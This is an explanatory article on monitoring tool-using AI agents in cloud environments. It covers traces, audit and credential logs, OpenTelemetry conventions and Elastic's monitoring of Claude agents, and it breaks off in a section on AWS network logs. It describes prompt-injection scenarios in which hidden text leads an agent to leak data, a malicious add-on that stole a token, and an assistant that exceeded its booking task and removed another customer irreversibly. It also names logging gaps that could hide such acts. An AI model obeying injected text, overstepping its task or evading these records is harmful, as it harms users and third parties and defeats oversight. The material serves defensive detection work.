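# Security monitoring of tool-using AI agents in cloud environments: telemetry sources and detection layers

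## How an agent acts in a cloud and where records arise

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and using them to choose its next step. Many organisations now run agents in a cloud, on storage, databases and computers rented from a provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. An agent there can read files, query databases, send messages and change settings, often with no person watching. Security monitoring means recording this activity, finding actions that should not have occurred and, where there is time, stopping them.

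These records, called telemetry, are the logs, traces, metrics and events that a running system emits about what it does. Security teams have long read telemetry from ordinary software, but agents make this harder because their behavior varies. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, notes that an agent can act differently on identical prompts, start secondary tasks that its operators do not see, and work faster than people can follow.

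### One ordinary request

Suppose a company uses an agent to check supplier invoices. The invoices are files in cloud storage, the purchase orders are in a database, and the agent sends e-mail through a separate mail program. An accounts clerk asks the agent to compare an invoice for forty chairs with the purchase order and e-mail the result to the purchasing manager. The figures match, the agent sends the e-mail, and nothing goes wrong.

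The clerk signs in to a web application and types her request. The application's log can record who signed in and when. The application connects to the harness, the software that runs the model in a loop, gives it context and carries out its tool calls. If its developers have set up tracing, the harness then opens a trace, the linked record of one task. Each timed step in the trace, such as a model call or a tool call, is a span.

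The harness then calls the model, sending it the standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the clerk's request. It can write a span containing the text it sent, the reply, the exact model version and the time taken. A company that routes its model traffic through a gateway gets a second copy there, but only of the traffic that passes through the gateway. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney report in *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* that engineers at the monitoring company Datadog found agents that contacted providers such as OpenAI directly, which an inventory based on gateway traffic would have missed.

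The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. In this example, the function reads files and the argument is the name of the invoice. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model only emits the request; other code performs the operation, and the result goes back to the model in the next call. For most tools, that code belongs to the customer, whose harness can log the call before and after running it. A few tools, including web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's servers. For these, the customer can read in the response what ran and what came back, but cannot verify it on a machine of its own.

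To fetch the file, the harness needs a credential, since the storage service rejects anonymous requests. It can get one from the cloud's identity service, ideally a token that expires when the job is done. The identity service can log which identity requested which credential. On Amazon's cloud, AWS, the customer can choose to log this activity for agents. AWS's *Logging data events* lists agent identities and the "token vault" of its agent platform among the sources. Later records will show the identity the credential carries, which may be the agent's own. If the agent uses the clerk's token instead, the records will show the clerk's identity whether she or the agent opened the file.

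The storage service then checks the credential and returns the invoice. This can produce an entry in the audit log, the cloud provider's record of which identity called which of its interfaces, when and with what result. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* describes the purpose as answering "who did what, where, and when?" Whether this read produces an entry depends on the distinction between control-plane operations, which create or change resources, and data-plane operations, which do the resources' everyday work. As AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains, creating a storage bucket (a named container for files) is a control-plane operation, and fetching a file from it is a data-plane operation.

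According to AWS's *Logging management events*, AWS logs control-plane operations unless the customer turns this off, but it logs data-plane operations only for the resource types that the customer has added, and charges extra for them. Google Cloud always logs administrative activity but, except in the BigQuery data warehouse, logs data access only if the customer enables it, according to its *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs*. The invoice agent works almost entirely in the data plane. With default settings on either cloud, the audit log would record the agent creating a bucket but not reading invoices from one.

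The read also needs a network connection. The cloud's network log can record the two addresses, the time and the amount of data, but not the content of encrypted traffic. Opening the connection on the agent's machine requires a system call, which is a program's request to the operating-system kernel. Monitoring software can record system calls, including those that open files, along with the process that made them. On Linux it often does this through eBPF, which runs small verified programs in the kernel.

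Finally, the invoice text returns to the harness, which adds it to the next prompt and can also record it in the span for the tool call. The loop repeats for the database query and again for the mail. If the agent makes one tool call at a time, the clerk's request takes three tool calls and four model calls, the last of which produces the answer she reads.

The mail takes a different route from the file, through a tool server, which is a separate program that offers functions to agents. The harness connects to this server using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states as a design principle that the full conversation stays with the host (the application that contains the harness) and that each server receives only the context it needs. The tool server can therefore log the recipient and text of the message,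 but it has no record of the invoice and purchase order on which the message was based. If the tool server uses its own credential with the mail service, the service's log may name the tool server and omit the agent.

The company can place a tool gateway between the harness and the tool server to record, check or refuse tool calls. A sample request from the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, illustrates the July 2026 version of the protocol. Each request is self-contained, with the function's name in a header and the name and arguments in the body. A gateway can apply a rule such as "mail only to company addresses" using this information alone, but the request does not show whether the clerk asked for any mail to be sent.

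### What each record leaves out

| Record | Who writes it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Application log | The company's application | What the agent did after the request |
| Trace | The harness | Anything that ran outside the instrumented code |
| Gateway log | The tool gateway | Calls by other routes; the conversation behind a call |
| Credential log | The cloud's identity service | The purpose of the credential |
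| Audit log | The cloud provider | The prompt; data reads, unless the customer enabled them |
| Network log | The cloud provider | The content of encrypted traffic |
| Operating-system record | Monitoring software on the agent's machine | The clerk's request; tools that run elsewhere |

The trace comes closest to a full account of the task, so its reliability matters to an investigator. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe the harness as the place where audit evidence is "produced or lost". They want harness code to write every entry, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, and to keep the entries in a store that the agent cannot modify. The monitoring framework in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) similarly lets agents send events to the log but not read or change existing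 entries.

Protecting log entries does not help with events that were never logged. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified audits of multi-agent systems, argues that the usual trace formats have no field that ties a span to a signed identity and no way to prove that a trace is complete. In a case described by Levine and colleagues, Datadog's researchers ran a controlled test to reproduce a malicious add-on for the coding agent Claude Code that they had found in circulation. Commands in the add-on ran while the harness was still preparing the prompt and sent an access token to the attacker. The model then read the add-on and refused to run it. Someone who had only the model's inputs and outputs would have seen the correct refusal but not the theft.

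Traces also tend to omit fields that a security team would want. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed stored agent runs through an automatic policy checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the checker could not apply rules about the order of events and could only flag risky types of action.

### Why harmful conduct can look normal

When the invoice agent asks for a file, the storage service checks whether the agent's identity has permission to read it. The agent has permission to read files, query orders and send mail because its job requires all three. Harmful actions within these permissions pass the same checks as useful ones and leave the same kinds of log entry. If text hidden in an invoice led the agent to mail supplier data to a stranger, the logs would contain a permitted read, a permitted query and a delivered message.

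The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical scenario close to this one. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, e-mail and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Because these actions occur under the agent's trusted identity, the audit logs "appear legitimate", which delays detection. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for this pattern, in which someone who lacks a certain power gets a trusted party to exercise it for them.

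A correct result does not show that the agent behaved well, but a clerk who receives one has no reason to look further. On APEX-Harm, a benchmark of office-style tasks that Shah and Kathrotia cite, agents often delivered correct work and also took an action that nobody had authorised.

Harmful conduct usually shows up as a mismatch between records, such as a message that fits no request or a file read that belongs to no task. To find the mismatch, an investigator has to know which entries belong together. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the security of open agent systems, sketches an audit entry for a single tool call, with links to the session, the agent's plan at that moment, the call itself and the permission token it used. An investigator could use these links to find which calls in a session used a given token after the plan had changed. The entry is a design example, and most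 of the records in the table above have no such links unless someone adds them.

### Four problems with similar traces

A monitor of the invoice agent may be used to detect any of four problems. These can produce nearly the same entries in an audit log but call for different responses.

Prompt injection occurs when an agent wrongly treats text it reads, such as text in an invoice, a web page or a tool's output, as an instruction. Shah and Kathrotia report that an agent built on a leading model of its time followed injected instructions in about a quarter of the test cases in the InjecAgent benchmark. The best evidence is in the trace, where the injected text appears in a tool result shortly before the agent departs from its task. Revoking the user's access would not help, because the user did nothing wrong.

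An agent can also exceed its task without an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user beyond the permitted timeframe and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user wanted a booking but had not approved these steps, and the agent could not reverse the removal. A search for hostile text would miss such a case. A reviewer has to compare the user's request with the agent's actions, which requires a record of both and some judgement about what the request implied.

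Sometimes the harmful instruction comes from the user. The joint guidance describes a hypothetical insider who asks a software-update agent to apply a security patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its own permissions allow it, although the insider has no right to delete logs. A monitor that checks only whether actions match the request will not flag the deletion. The monitor should also compare each action with what the user is allowed to do, so the user's identity has to be passed with the request all the way to the tool.

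An attacker who has copied an agent's key or token can call the storage service directly, without involving the agent, and the call will appear in the audit log under the agent's identity. The guidance attributes such thefts to keys that organisations never change, share among several agents or protect poorly. It also says that detection models tuned to normal behaviour may miss the deception. One possible sign of theft is a file read in the audit log with no matching tool call in any trace. This sign is reliable only if the traces are complete, because the read may also come from a legitimate agent that nobody instrumented.

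A single incident can involve more than one of these. The attack through a malicious add-on that Datadog studied began with planted content and ended with a stolen credential. Removing only the add-on would have left the attacker with a working token.

### Recording, detecting and blocking

Recording, detecting and blocking are separate functions, and a system can have one without the others, though vendors often sell all three as "monitoring". In a July 2026 note, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists them separately as logging, alerts for anomalous behaviour, and mechanisms to interrupt or halt an agent.

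Recording an agent's actions does not stop any of them, but alerts and investigations depend on these records. The main difficulty is volume. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* estimates that a single agent with several MCP tools may generate dozens of records within seconds, while hundreds of harmless agents run beside it. Prompts and tool results may also contain personal data and passwords, so a full trace needs protection too. *Clawed and Dangerous* suggests storing hashes (short fingerprints computed from the data) in place of raw arguments and outputs. An investigator can then confirm that a given text passed through a tool, but cannot recover the text if no copy was kept elsewhere.

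Detection means picking out the records that deserve attention. Many organisations do this in a SIEM (security information and event management) system, a central store where they search and correlate security records. The detector may be a fixed rule, a comparison with the agent's usual behaviour, or a model reviewer, a second language model that reads the agent's record and judges whether the agent acted acceptably. Because reading every record with a model is slow and expensive, *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* applies fixed rules first and sends the reviewer only the actions they select.

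An alert may be wrong. One of Datadog's detections links a prompt that looks like an attempt to extract data with sensitive tool output later in the same session. Levine and colleagues say that a match does not prove that any data left, and that unusual behaviour on its own is a lead to investigate. The number of leads a team can handle depends on precision, the share of alerts that turn out to be real problems. When harmful tasks are rare, even a low error rate on harmless tasks can produce more false alerts than correct ones. Suppose that a company's agents complete 10,000 tasks a day, ten of them harmful, and that a detector flags 90% of the harmful tasks and 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise nine correct alerts and about a hundred false ones, a precision of roughly 8%.

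Blocking has to happen before the action takes effect. The harness or the tool gateway can refuse a call, the cloud service can deny permission, and a person can withhold approval. The joint guidance recommends human approval where errors would have serious consequences, and recommends holding requests to delete logs until someone has reviewed them. A blocking check has to work quickly and with partial evidence, because the later steps that would make the agent's purpose clear have not happened yet. A wrongly refused call also does more harm than a false alert, because it leaves an invoice unpaid or a customer without an answer. If the check comes too late, an alert can still start an investigation, but it cannot stop an email that has already been sent.

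## Application traces: OpenTelemetry and Elastic's monitoring of Claude agents

Each harness can write its trace in its own format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that develops common formats and tools for telemetry, is drafting standard names for the steps of an agent's work. The software company Elastic has described how its security team collects records from two of Anthropic's agents and sends them to a SIEM.

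### Spans and their attributes

For generative AI, OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions (its standard names) define a type of span for each main step. An `invoke_agent` span covers one run of an agent. A model call's span is typically named `chat` followed by the model's name. An `execute_tool` span covers one tool call, and Greptime (2026), a database vendor, reports that version 1.41 of the conventions began requiring the tool's name in the span's name.

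Each span carries attributes, which are named fields with values. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires two attributes on an agent span, the operation and the AI provider. It requires others only when the software has them, including the agent's name, ID and version, the requested model, and a conversation ID that links the tasks of one session. It recommends including token counts and the reason the model stopped.

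OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists nearly the same fields for model calls. It has separate fields for the model requested and the model used, since a request for "gpt-4" may go to a particular dated version. The provider field can be wrong because many companies offer their models through an interface that copies OpenAI's, and the tracing software may then record OpenAI as the provider. OpenTelemetry suggests also using the server address and model names to identify the provider.

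Three identifiers join the spans into a trace. All spans of a task share a trace ID, and each has its own span ID. Each span except the first also records the span ID of its parent, the step that started it. If a step calls software on another machine, the caller can send the trace ID and its own span ID in a request header. If the other machine's software reads the header, its spans join the same trace.

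The following trace is invented. It shows the invoice agent's task, with shortened identifiers and times in seconds.

| Span ID | Parent | Name | Start | Duration | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | none | `invoke_agent invoice-checker` | 0.0 | 9.0 | |
| b1 | a1 | `chat example-model` | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1,150 |
| c1 | a1 | `execute_tool read_file` | 1.8 | 0.3 | |
| b2 | a1 | `chat example-model` | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2,900 |
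| c2 | a1 | `execute_tool query_orders` | 4.5 | 0.2 | |
| b3 | a1 | `chat example-model` | 4.7 | 2.2 | 3,200 |
| c3 | a1 | `execute_tool send_mail` | 6.9 | 0.6 | |
| b4 | a1 | `chat example-model` | 7.5 | 1.5 | 3,350 |

Although this trace contains no text, an analyst can see that the model's input more than doubled after the file read, because the invoice had become part of the prompt, and that the agent sent an email about five seconds later. The trace does not show who received the email or whether the invoice contained a hidden instruction.

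### An unfinished standard

In April 2026 OpenTelemetry marked both specifications "Development", its label for conventions that may still change. In May Greptime found the same label and no public date for a stable version. A notice on OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* page now directs readers to a separate repository, where work continues. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that this repository still had the Development label and no official release on August 21. However, Business Tech Navigator, a secondary source, describes a stable release from the same repository. Wang's account gives a date and agrees with OpenTelemetry's earlier pages, so the conventions were probably still unfinished in late August.

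Because the standard is unfinished, its field names can change and break a security team's queries. Version 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to Greptime. Anthropic's *Monitoring* page for Claude Code still listed the old name in September 2026, so a query that selects model calls by the new name would miss every call made by Claude Code. Companies will probably see both names for some time, because OpenTelemetry asks developers of existing tracing software not to switch versions by default.

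### From staff machines to the SIEM

*Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* (Niemi, 2026) describes a system that Elastic's security team built to monitor the Claude agents used by the company's staff. It covers Claude Code, which engineers run from the command line, and Claude Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop app that can read files, run code in a sandbox and search the web. Both run on staff machines rather than cloud servers, but they reach company services such as Slack, GitHub and Jira through MCP connectors. Their telemetry is also relevant to cloud agents. According to Anthropic, agents built with its Agent SDK emit the same data because the SDK runs the same program as Claude Code.

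Elastic collects events, which are separate log entries, not spans. Claude Code can also export spans, but that feature is in beta and off by default. Niemi lists five event types for the two agents. The right-hand column below gives Claude Code's default settings, according to Anthropic.

| Event | What it records | What Claude Code omits by default |
|---|---|---|
| `user_prompt` | That a user made a request, and its length | The text of the request |
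| `api_request` | Model, token counts, cost, duration | The text sent and received |
| `tool_decision` | Whether a tool call was allowed, and by what | The arguments; the names of MCP tools that users have added |
| `tool_result` | Tool, success or failure, duration, size of the result | The arguments and output; the names of MCP tools that users have added |
| `api_error` | Error message and status code | The text of the failed request |

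Anthropic now documents more than two dozen event types for Claude Code. Several are useful for security: changes of permission mode, logins, connections to MCP servers, and the installation or loading of plugins. After an incident like the one Datadog's researchers reproduced, a security team could use the plugin events to search for other machines that had loaded the malicious add-on, if it came as a plugin.

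Every event includes a session ID and a prompt ID, and usually the user's e-mail address and organisation. The prompt ID links a request to all the model calls and tool calls made before the next request, so it partly serves the same purpose as parent and child spans in a trace. Another ID links the decision on a tool call to its result.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, the event counter restarts with each Claude Code process, whereas Niemi describes it as rising steadily within each session. When a user resumes an old session, the restart can give later events the same numbers as earlier ones, or lower numbers. An investigator who sorts by the counter alone could conclude that the agent sent a file before reading it. Anthropic advises sorting by timestamp and using the counter only to break ties.

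The events travel from the staff machine to a gateway, Elastic's version of the OpenTelemetry Collector, which receives and forwards telemetry. The gateway checks an access token, labels each event according to the agent that sent it, and writes the event to Elasticsearch, the company's search database. Tool arguments arrive as a single block of text, so a processing step splits them into fields that analysts can search. Customers of Elastic's cloud service can send events there directly, without the gateway.

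Administrators deliver Claude Code's export settings through device-management software, and users cannot override them. For Cowork, administrators enter the collector's address in Anthropic's admin portal.

Coverage can fail at two points on this route without an error message. First, Cowork sends its telemetry from inside its sandbox. If the company restricts the sandbox's network access and has not allowlisted the collector, the sandbox silently drops the events, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring* page for Cowork. Second, Elastic's published gateway rule matches the service names `claude-code` and `cowork`, but Claude Code sessions started in the desktop app now use the name `claude-code-desktop`. Their events would therefore go to a general store without the searchable fields, and detections written for the Claude Code store would not cover them. A team can find both gaps by starting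 a test session in each product and checking that its events arrive in the right place.

### The detections Elastic plans

Niemi describes the detections as uses that Elastic is "building" towards, and gives no alert counts, false-alarm rates or incidents. His post is good evidence that the data can reach a SIEM, but it does not show how well anyone can detect harm with that data.

The simplest detections are based on single tool calls. An analyst can search for unusual shell commands, calls to unexpected MCP servers, or every use of a Slack tool. If a call looks suspicious, the analyst can use the session ID to find the user's request and the sequence of tools that ran. Niemi also suggests alerts on unusually expensive sessions. These could catch an agent stuck in a loop, but they would probably miss one that mails a single confidential file to the wrong person, because that session costs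 almost nothing to run.

Elastic's third set of detections uses the record of approvals to find users who let risky tools run without asking for approval. Each decision event gives its source, which can be a setting, a hook (a script that the company or user has set to run at certain points), or the user, who may have approved one call or chosen to allow the tool from then on. These labels are less useful for this purpose than they appear, because in an ordinary interactive session Claude Code records the choice to always allow a tool only once. Later calls under that rule have the source `config`, as do calls that company policy allows and calls to tools that Anthropic considers inherently safe. Anthropic notes that the event does not indicate which of these applied. Counting "always allow" choices would therefore show how often users made them, but not how many calls ran as a result.

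The most informative detection combines the agent's events with records from the operating system. Elastic's endpoint product, Elastic Defend, records which processes start, which files they write and which connections they open. When Claude Code runs a shell command, its event contains the command itself, and Elastic Defend records the effects. Niemi matches the two by machine and time, which works well when one agent is active. If several sessions run at once on the same machine, commands run in the same second could be hard to tell apart.

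Neither agent's telemetry covers chats on Anthropic's website or changes that administrators make. Niemi recommends adding Anthropic's enterprise audit log to cover both. Elastic explains in a post on that log that an analyst can then see in one timeline that someone connected a new MCP server and what agents did with it afterwards.

### Content capture and privacy

By default, OpenTelemetry and Claude Code both leave the text of prompts out of their records. OpenTelemetry makes prompts, replies and tool definitions optional and warns that prompts and replies are likely to contain personal data. Claude Code redacts prompts and tool arguments, and has separate settings for recording prompts, tool arguments, the content of tool results and complete requests to the model.

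The default settings leave out much of what an investigator needs. Suppose that an engineer at Elastic asks Claude Code to summarise a bug report, and hidden text in the report leads the agent to post an access key in a public Slack channel. By default, the events would show a request of about 60 characters and two successful calls to a tool named `mcp_tool`. This placeholder replaces the name of any tool from a user-added MCP server, so reading the bug report and posting to Slack would look the same. The investigator would know who started the session and when, but not that the agent had posted a message.

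Elastic turns on logging of prompts and tool arguments. The events would contain the engineer's request, the name of the Slack tool and the text of the message, although Claude Code cuts arguments longer than 512 characters. The hidden instruction would be missing because it was in the bug report, which the agent read through a tool, and these events do not include tool output. Elastic's published configuration does not turn on the settings that capture tool output. An investigator could see that the agent had departed from the request but would have to open the bug report to find out why. If someone had edited or deleted the report by then, the cause might remain unknown.

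To record what the agent read, a company has to capture tool content in the beta spans or log the complete requests to the model. Each complete request contains the standing instructions, all earlier messages and the tool results, so in a session with fifty model calls the first message can appear in fifty log entries. Claude Code cuts each entry at about 60,000 characters by default, which could remove a relevant passage, but a company can write uncut copies to files instead. The model's extended thinking, the text it generates while working towards an answer, is always redacted.

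Full capture copies everything the agents handle into the log store, including source code, customer records, private questions from staff, and passwords typed into commands. Everyone with access to the store can then read material that the original systems may have restricted to a few people, and an attacker who breaks in gets all of it. Anthropic leaves customers to filter sensitive values in the store. Filtering works fairly well for values with a fixed format, such as access keys, but poorly for free text, such as a sentence about an employee's illness.

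A reasonable compromise is to record tool names and arguments for every session and keep full content in a separate store that fewer people can access, with a short retention period. Names and arguments are enough for most of the detections Niemi describes. Full content is mainly useful after an alert, when an investigator needs to know what the agent had read.

Administrators also need to check each product's settings. Niemi wrote in April 2026 that Cowork exports prompts and tool details automatically. By June, Anthropic's documentation described Cowork as exporting only metadata unless content export is turned on. A team that relied on the earlier description could discover during an investigation that the content had not been exported.

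### AgentTrace

Some researchers want traces to include more of what happens inside the agent. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) presents a Python package that writes three kinds of log. The operational log records the methods the agent's code runs. The cognitive log holds prompts, replies and any reasoning the model wrote out. The contextual log covers exchanges with outside systems, such as web requests, database queries and file access.

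The AgentTrace package replaces each public method of the agent with a wrapper. When the agent's code calls the method, the wrapper records the start of the call and a summary of the arguments, then runs the original method. If the result contains a marked passage of reasoning, the wrapper moves it to the cognitive log. It then records how long the method took, or the error if it failed. For outside systems, AgentTrace relies on OpenTelemetry's software, which modifies common Python libraries so that each request or query produces a span. All entries have the same basic fields, including a trace ID and a span ID, so an investigator can follow a line of reasoning to the database query that came after it.

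If the invoice agent's model wrote "the invoice tells me to forward these figures" before sending an email, the cognitive log would point directly to a prompt injection. But the model does not have to write down its reasons, and Shah and Kathrotia warn that those it does write may be wrong. If a reply has no marked reasoning, AgentTrace passes it through unchanged, and that part of the cognitive log stays empty.

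The paper claims "minimal overhead" and better security analysis, but reports no experiments. It does not measure delay, test any attacks, or compare investigators with and without the extra logs. If export fails, AgentTrace falls back to local files and lets the agent continue. This protects the agent's work, but the central store receives nothing during the outage. The wrappers also run in the same process as the agent, so they cannot record a separate program that the agent starts.

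### Coverage and authorisation

All of these traces contain only what instrumented code reports. If Claude Code runs a script, its event can include the command that started the script, but not the files the script opened or the addresses it contacted. With tracing on, Claude Code passes the trace ID to the shell, and a program with its own OpenTelemetry code can add spans to the same trace, but an ordinary script has no such code. Similarly, the event for an MCP call records the call and the size of the response, but not what the server did. AlSayyad and colleagues mention AgentSight, a research system that uses eBPF to observe the agent from the operating system and can record actions missing from the trace.

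Even a complete trace would not show who authorised an action. OpenTelemetry's agent span identifies the software, including the agent's version and the model that answered, but none of its required or recommended attributes identifies the person who made the request or approved the action. A detector that uses only these fields cannot distinguish a permitted user from an unauthorised one, whether a company builds it or a provider such as Google Cloud runs it as a service.

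Claude Code's events also record the user's e-mail address and the source of each approval. The address belongs to whoever started the session, because Claude Code has no account of its own. In the Slack example, the event that records the leaked key would carry the engineer's address, just as it would if she had asked for the message. Only comparing the event with her request would suggest that she hadn't.

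The address is also missing when Claude Code uses a plain API key or reaches the model through the AI services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, because the session then has no Claude account. The events identify only the installation and the session, so the company has to add the user's identity itself. An agent that serves a whole department from one cloud server could produce thousands of events under a single installation ID.

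The events also leave out the credential a connector used to sign in to Slack or GitHub, and that credential's permissions. To find out which identity the service accepted, an investigator has to check the service's own log.

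## Amazon Web Services: audit, data-access and network logs

CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, shows which identity a service accepted. It covers calls to AWS's own services, such as a request for a stored file, but not calls to Slack or GitHub. Suppose the invoice agent runs on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for hosting agents. It calls a model through the model service Bedrock, reads invoices from the storage service S3, and looks up purchase orders in the database service DynamoDB.

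### What AWS records by default

Data-plane logging is off by default, as are most other records of this agent's work.

| Record | Default | What the customer has to switch on |
|---|---|---|
| CloudTrail management events | 90 days of searchable history | A trail, to keep them longer |
| CloudTrail data events | Off | A trail that includes each resource type, such as S3 objects |
| Bedrock model-invocation log | Off | Logging in each region, with a destination |
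| AgentCore runtime | Metrics and a log group for service logs | Traces |
| AgentCore gateway and memory | Metrics | Logs and traces |
| AgentCore built-in tools | Metrics | Traces, and any logs the customer's own code writes |
| S3 server access logs | Off | Logging for each bucket |
| Network flow logs | Off | Logging for a network, subnet or interface |
| DNS query logs | Off | Logging for each network |

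AWS calls records of control-plane operations "management events". It lists updates to the targets of AgentCore's tool gateway (the tools and servers behind the gateway) among these events. The company could therefore see by default that someone had changed which tools the agent can reach.

Data events record data-plane operations, including tool calls through the gateway and `GetObject`, which reads a file from S3. According to AWS, they don't appear in CloudTrail's searchable event history. To keep them, the company needs a trail that delivers them to a storage bucket. A trail created after an incident won't include earlier reads.

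Even with data events turned on, AWS redacts the contents of gateway requests and responses, according to its *Understanding Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway CloudTrail events*. An investigator could see that the agent called the gateway, but not the text of an email it sent. The events do keep claims from the caller's JSON Web Token, a signed token that can contain a user ID.

Operations on the purchase orders appear in CloudTrail only because it can record DynamoDB item-level operations as data events. If the orders were in a PostgreSQL database on Amazon RDS, the agent's SQL queries would go straight to the database and not appear in CloudTrail. The company would need the database's own audit log, which shows a database user name but may not show the agent's AWS role.

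By default, AgentCore's own telemetry is mostly metrics. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data*, AgentCore automatically produces session metrics for each hosted agent. Metrics are counts and timings, so they could show a burst of activity but not which files the agent opened.

According to AWS's *Add observability to your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resources*, to get traces, customers must enable Transaction Search, a CloudWatch feature, once and then turn on tracing separately for the runtime and the gateway. To record the harness's own steps, developers must also add AWS's version of OpenTelemetry to the agent's code. The built-in tools provide no logs by default, including the code interpreter, in which an agent can run code it has written.

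### The text sent to the model

Bedrock's model-invocation log can contain the full request to the model, its reply, the token counts and the identity that made the call. An administrator has to enable the log, and AWS needs permission to write to the chosen destination. Because each request includes earlier tool results, the log would contain the invoice text that the harness passed to the model, including any hidden instruction, even if the harness had no tracing.

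The log covers every application that calls Bedrock in that account and region, so prompts from a staff chatbot could appear alongside those from the invoice agent. It raises the same privacy risks as capturing full content in a trace. It does not record calls to models outside Bedrock.

A single setting controls this log, so changes to that setting should trigger an alert. Detection.FYI's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified*, a copy of an Elastic detection rule, searches CloudTrail for such changes. According to the rule, a "single control-plane action can neutralize the entire data-plane detection stack". It also recommends checking that the organisation still owns and monitors the log's destination, because a change can leave logging on but send the records elsewhere. Administrators also trigger the alert when they set up logging or move it to a new bucket.

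### One file read in the audit log

The following CloudTrail record is invented and shortened. It shows the agent reading the invoice for forty chairs, with data events switched on for the bucket.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `eventTime` | 14 September 2026, 10:22:31 UTC | Time of the request |
| `eventName` | `GetObject` | The action: reading a file |
| `userIdentity.type` | `AssumedRole` | The caller used temporary credentials |
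| `sessionIssuer` | `invoice-agent` | The role that gave the caller its permissions |
| Session name, at the end of `userIdentity.arn` | `run-7f3a` | A label for this role session |
| `sourceIdentity` | `clerk-0417` | The person on whose behalf the session began, if someone set it |
| `accessKeyId` | `ASIAEXAMPLE` | The temporary key, without its secret part |
| `sourceIPAddress` | 10.0.4.17 | The address from which the request came |
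| `userAgent` | Amazon's Python library | The software that made the request, as that software reported it |
| `requestParameters` | Bucket `supplier-invoices`, file `chairs-0914.pdf` | The resource |
| `errorCode` | Absent | The request succeeded |
| `requestID` | `EXAMPLE9C2` | An identifier for this one request |

The record is good evidence that someone holding the temporary key read the file. It does not contain the clerk's request, the text of the invoice, or a trace ID.

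The request ID is the most exact way to link a CloudTrail record to the trace. S3 returns the ID with the file, and OpenTelemetry's instrumentation for Amazon's Python library can record it on the span for that call. An investigator can then find the span with the same ID instead of guessing from timestamps. Matching IDs also makes it easier to find reads that don't belong to any tool call, a possible sign of a stolen credential.

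S3 can also write server access logs, which record the requester, the file and the number of bytes sent. These logs are a cheaper record of reads, but AWS delivers them on a best-effort basis and does not promise that they are complete.

### Shared roles and separate roles

A role is a set of permissions that software can temporarily take on. If the company also runs a payroll agent and a customer-service agent, and all three agents use a role named `company-agents`, a record of the chairs invoice would show that role whichever agent read the file. The session name would be the only way to tell the agents apart, and only if their developers had chosen distinct names.

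Sharing one role among the three agents also weakens detection. The role needs every permission that any of them needs, so the customer-service agent could open a payroll file without being denied access. A detector that compares the role's activity with its past behaviour would find nothing unusual either, because the payroll agent reads such files every day. If the company suspended the role after an incident, all three agents would stop.

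When each agent has its own role, an attempt by the customer-service agent to read payroll data produces a denied request, or at least that role's first read of such data. Investigators can also search for one agent's activity without sorting through the others'. Microsoft goes further by giving agents separate identities in a company directory. On AWS, a separate role still identifies only the agent, so investigators need another step to find the run and the person behind it.

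### From a role session to a person

AWS's Security Token Service issues the temporary credentials for a role. The software that requests them can set a session name and a source identity, a second label that stays with the session even if the software later moves to another role. With both labels, the company can link the file read to the clerk:

1. The clerk signs in, and the application calls the agent with a session ID in an AgentCore header.
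2. The harness requests credentials for the role `invoice-agent`. It gives the run's ID as the session name and the clerk's user ID as the source identity.
3. CloudTrail records this request as a management event, including the ID of the new temporary key.
4. The harness reads the invoice with that key, and the data event contains the key's ID and both labels.

An investigator starts with the data event and works backwards, using the key ID to find the request for credentials and the run ID to find the trace and the application's sign-in log.

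The link breaks most easily when the harness skips the second step and uses the credentials that its hosting platform supplies, because the platform then chooses the session name. AWS Lambda, which runs short programs on demand, uses the function's name, so every run of a function has the same session name. A similar problem occurs when a harness saves credentials and reuses them for several tasks. A role session lasts an hour by default, and in that time an agent could serve dozens of clerks under the first clerk's session name.

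Labels can also be wrong. AWS checks that the harness is allowed to assume the role, but not that `clerk-0417` made the request. A bug in the harness, or an attacker who controls it, could attach the wrong user ID. User IDs in traces can be wrong too. According to AWS, AgentCore accepts a "baggage" header with values such as `userId=alice` and passes them between services. These values are useful for searching but do not prove who made the request. Claims from a signed sign-in token are better evidence if the gateway has checked the signature.

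A company should also log an ID for each task. AWS recommends reusing a session ID for related requests, so one AgentCore session may contain the chairs invoice and ten others. AgentCore's optional usage logs contain the session ID, the agent's name and the elapsed time, but they do not distinguish between tasks in the same session.

If a tool server has its own role, CloudTrail shows that role instead of the caller, so the chain also stops there unless the server has logged its caller.

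### Network and DNS logs

Each entry in an AWS network log, called a flow log, records the addresses, ports, times, number of packets, data volume, and whether the network's rules accepted or rejected the traffic. Entries do not include role names or file names.

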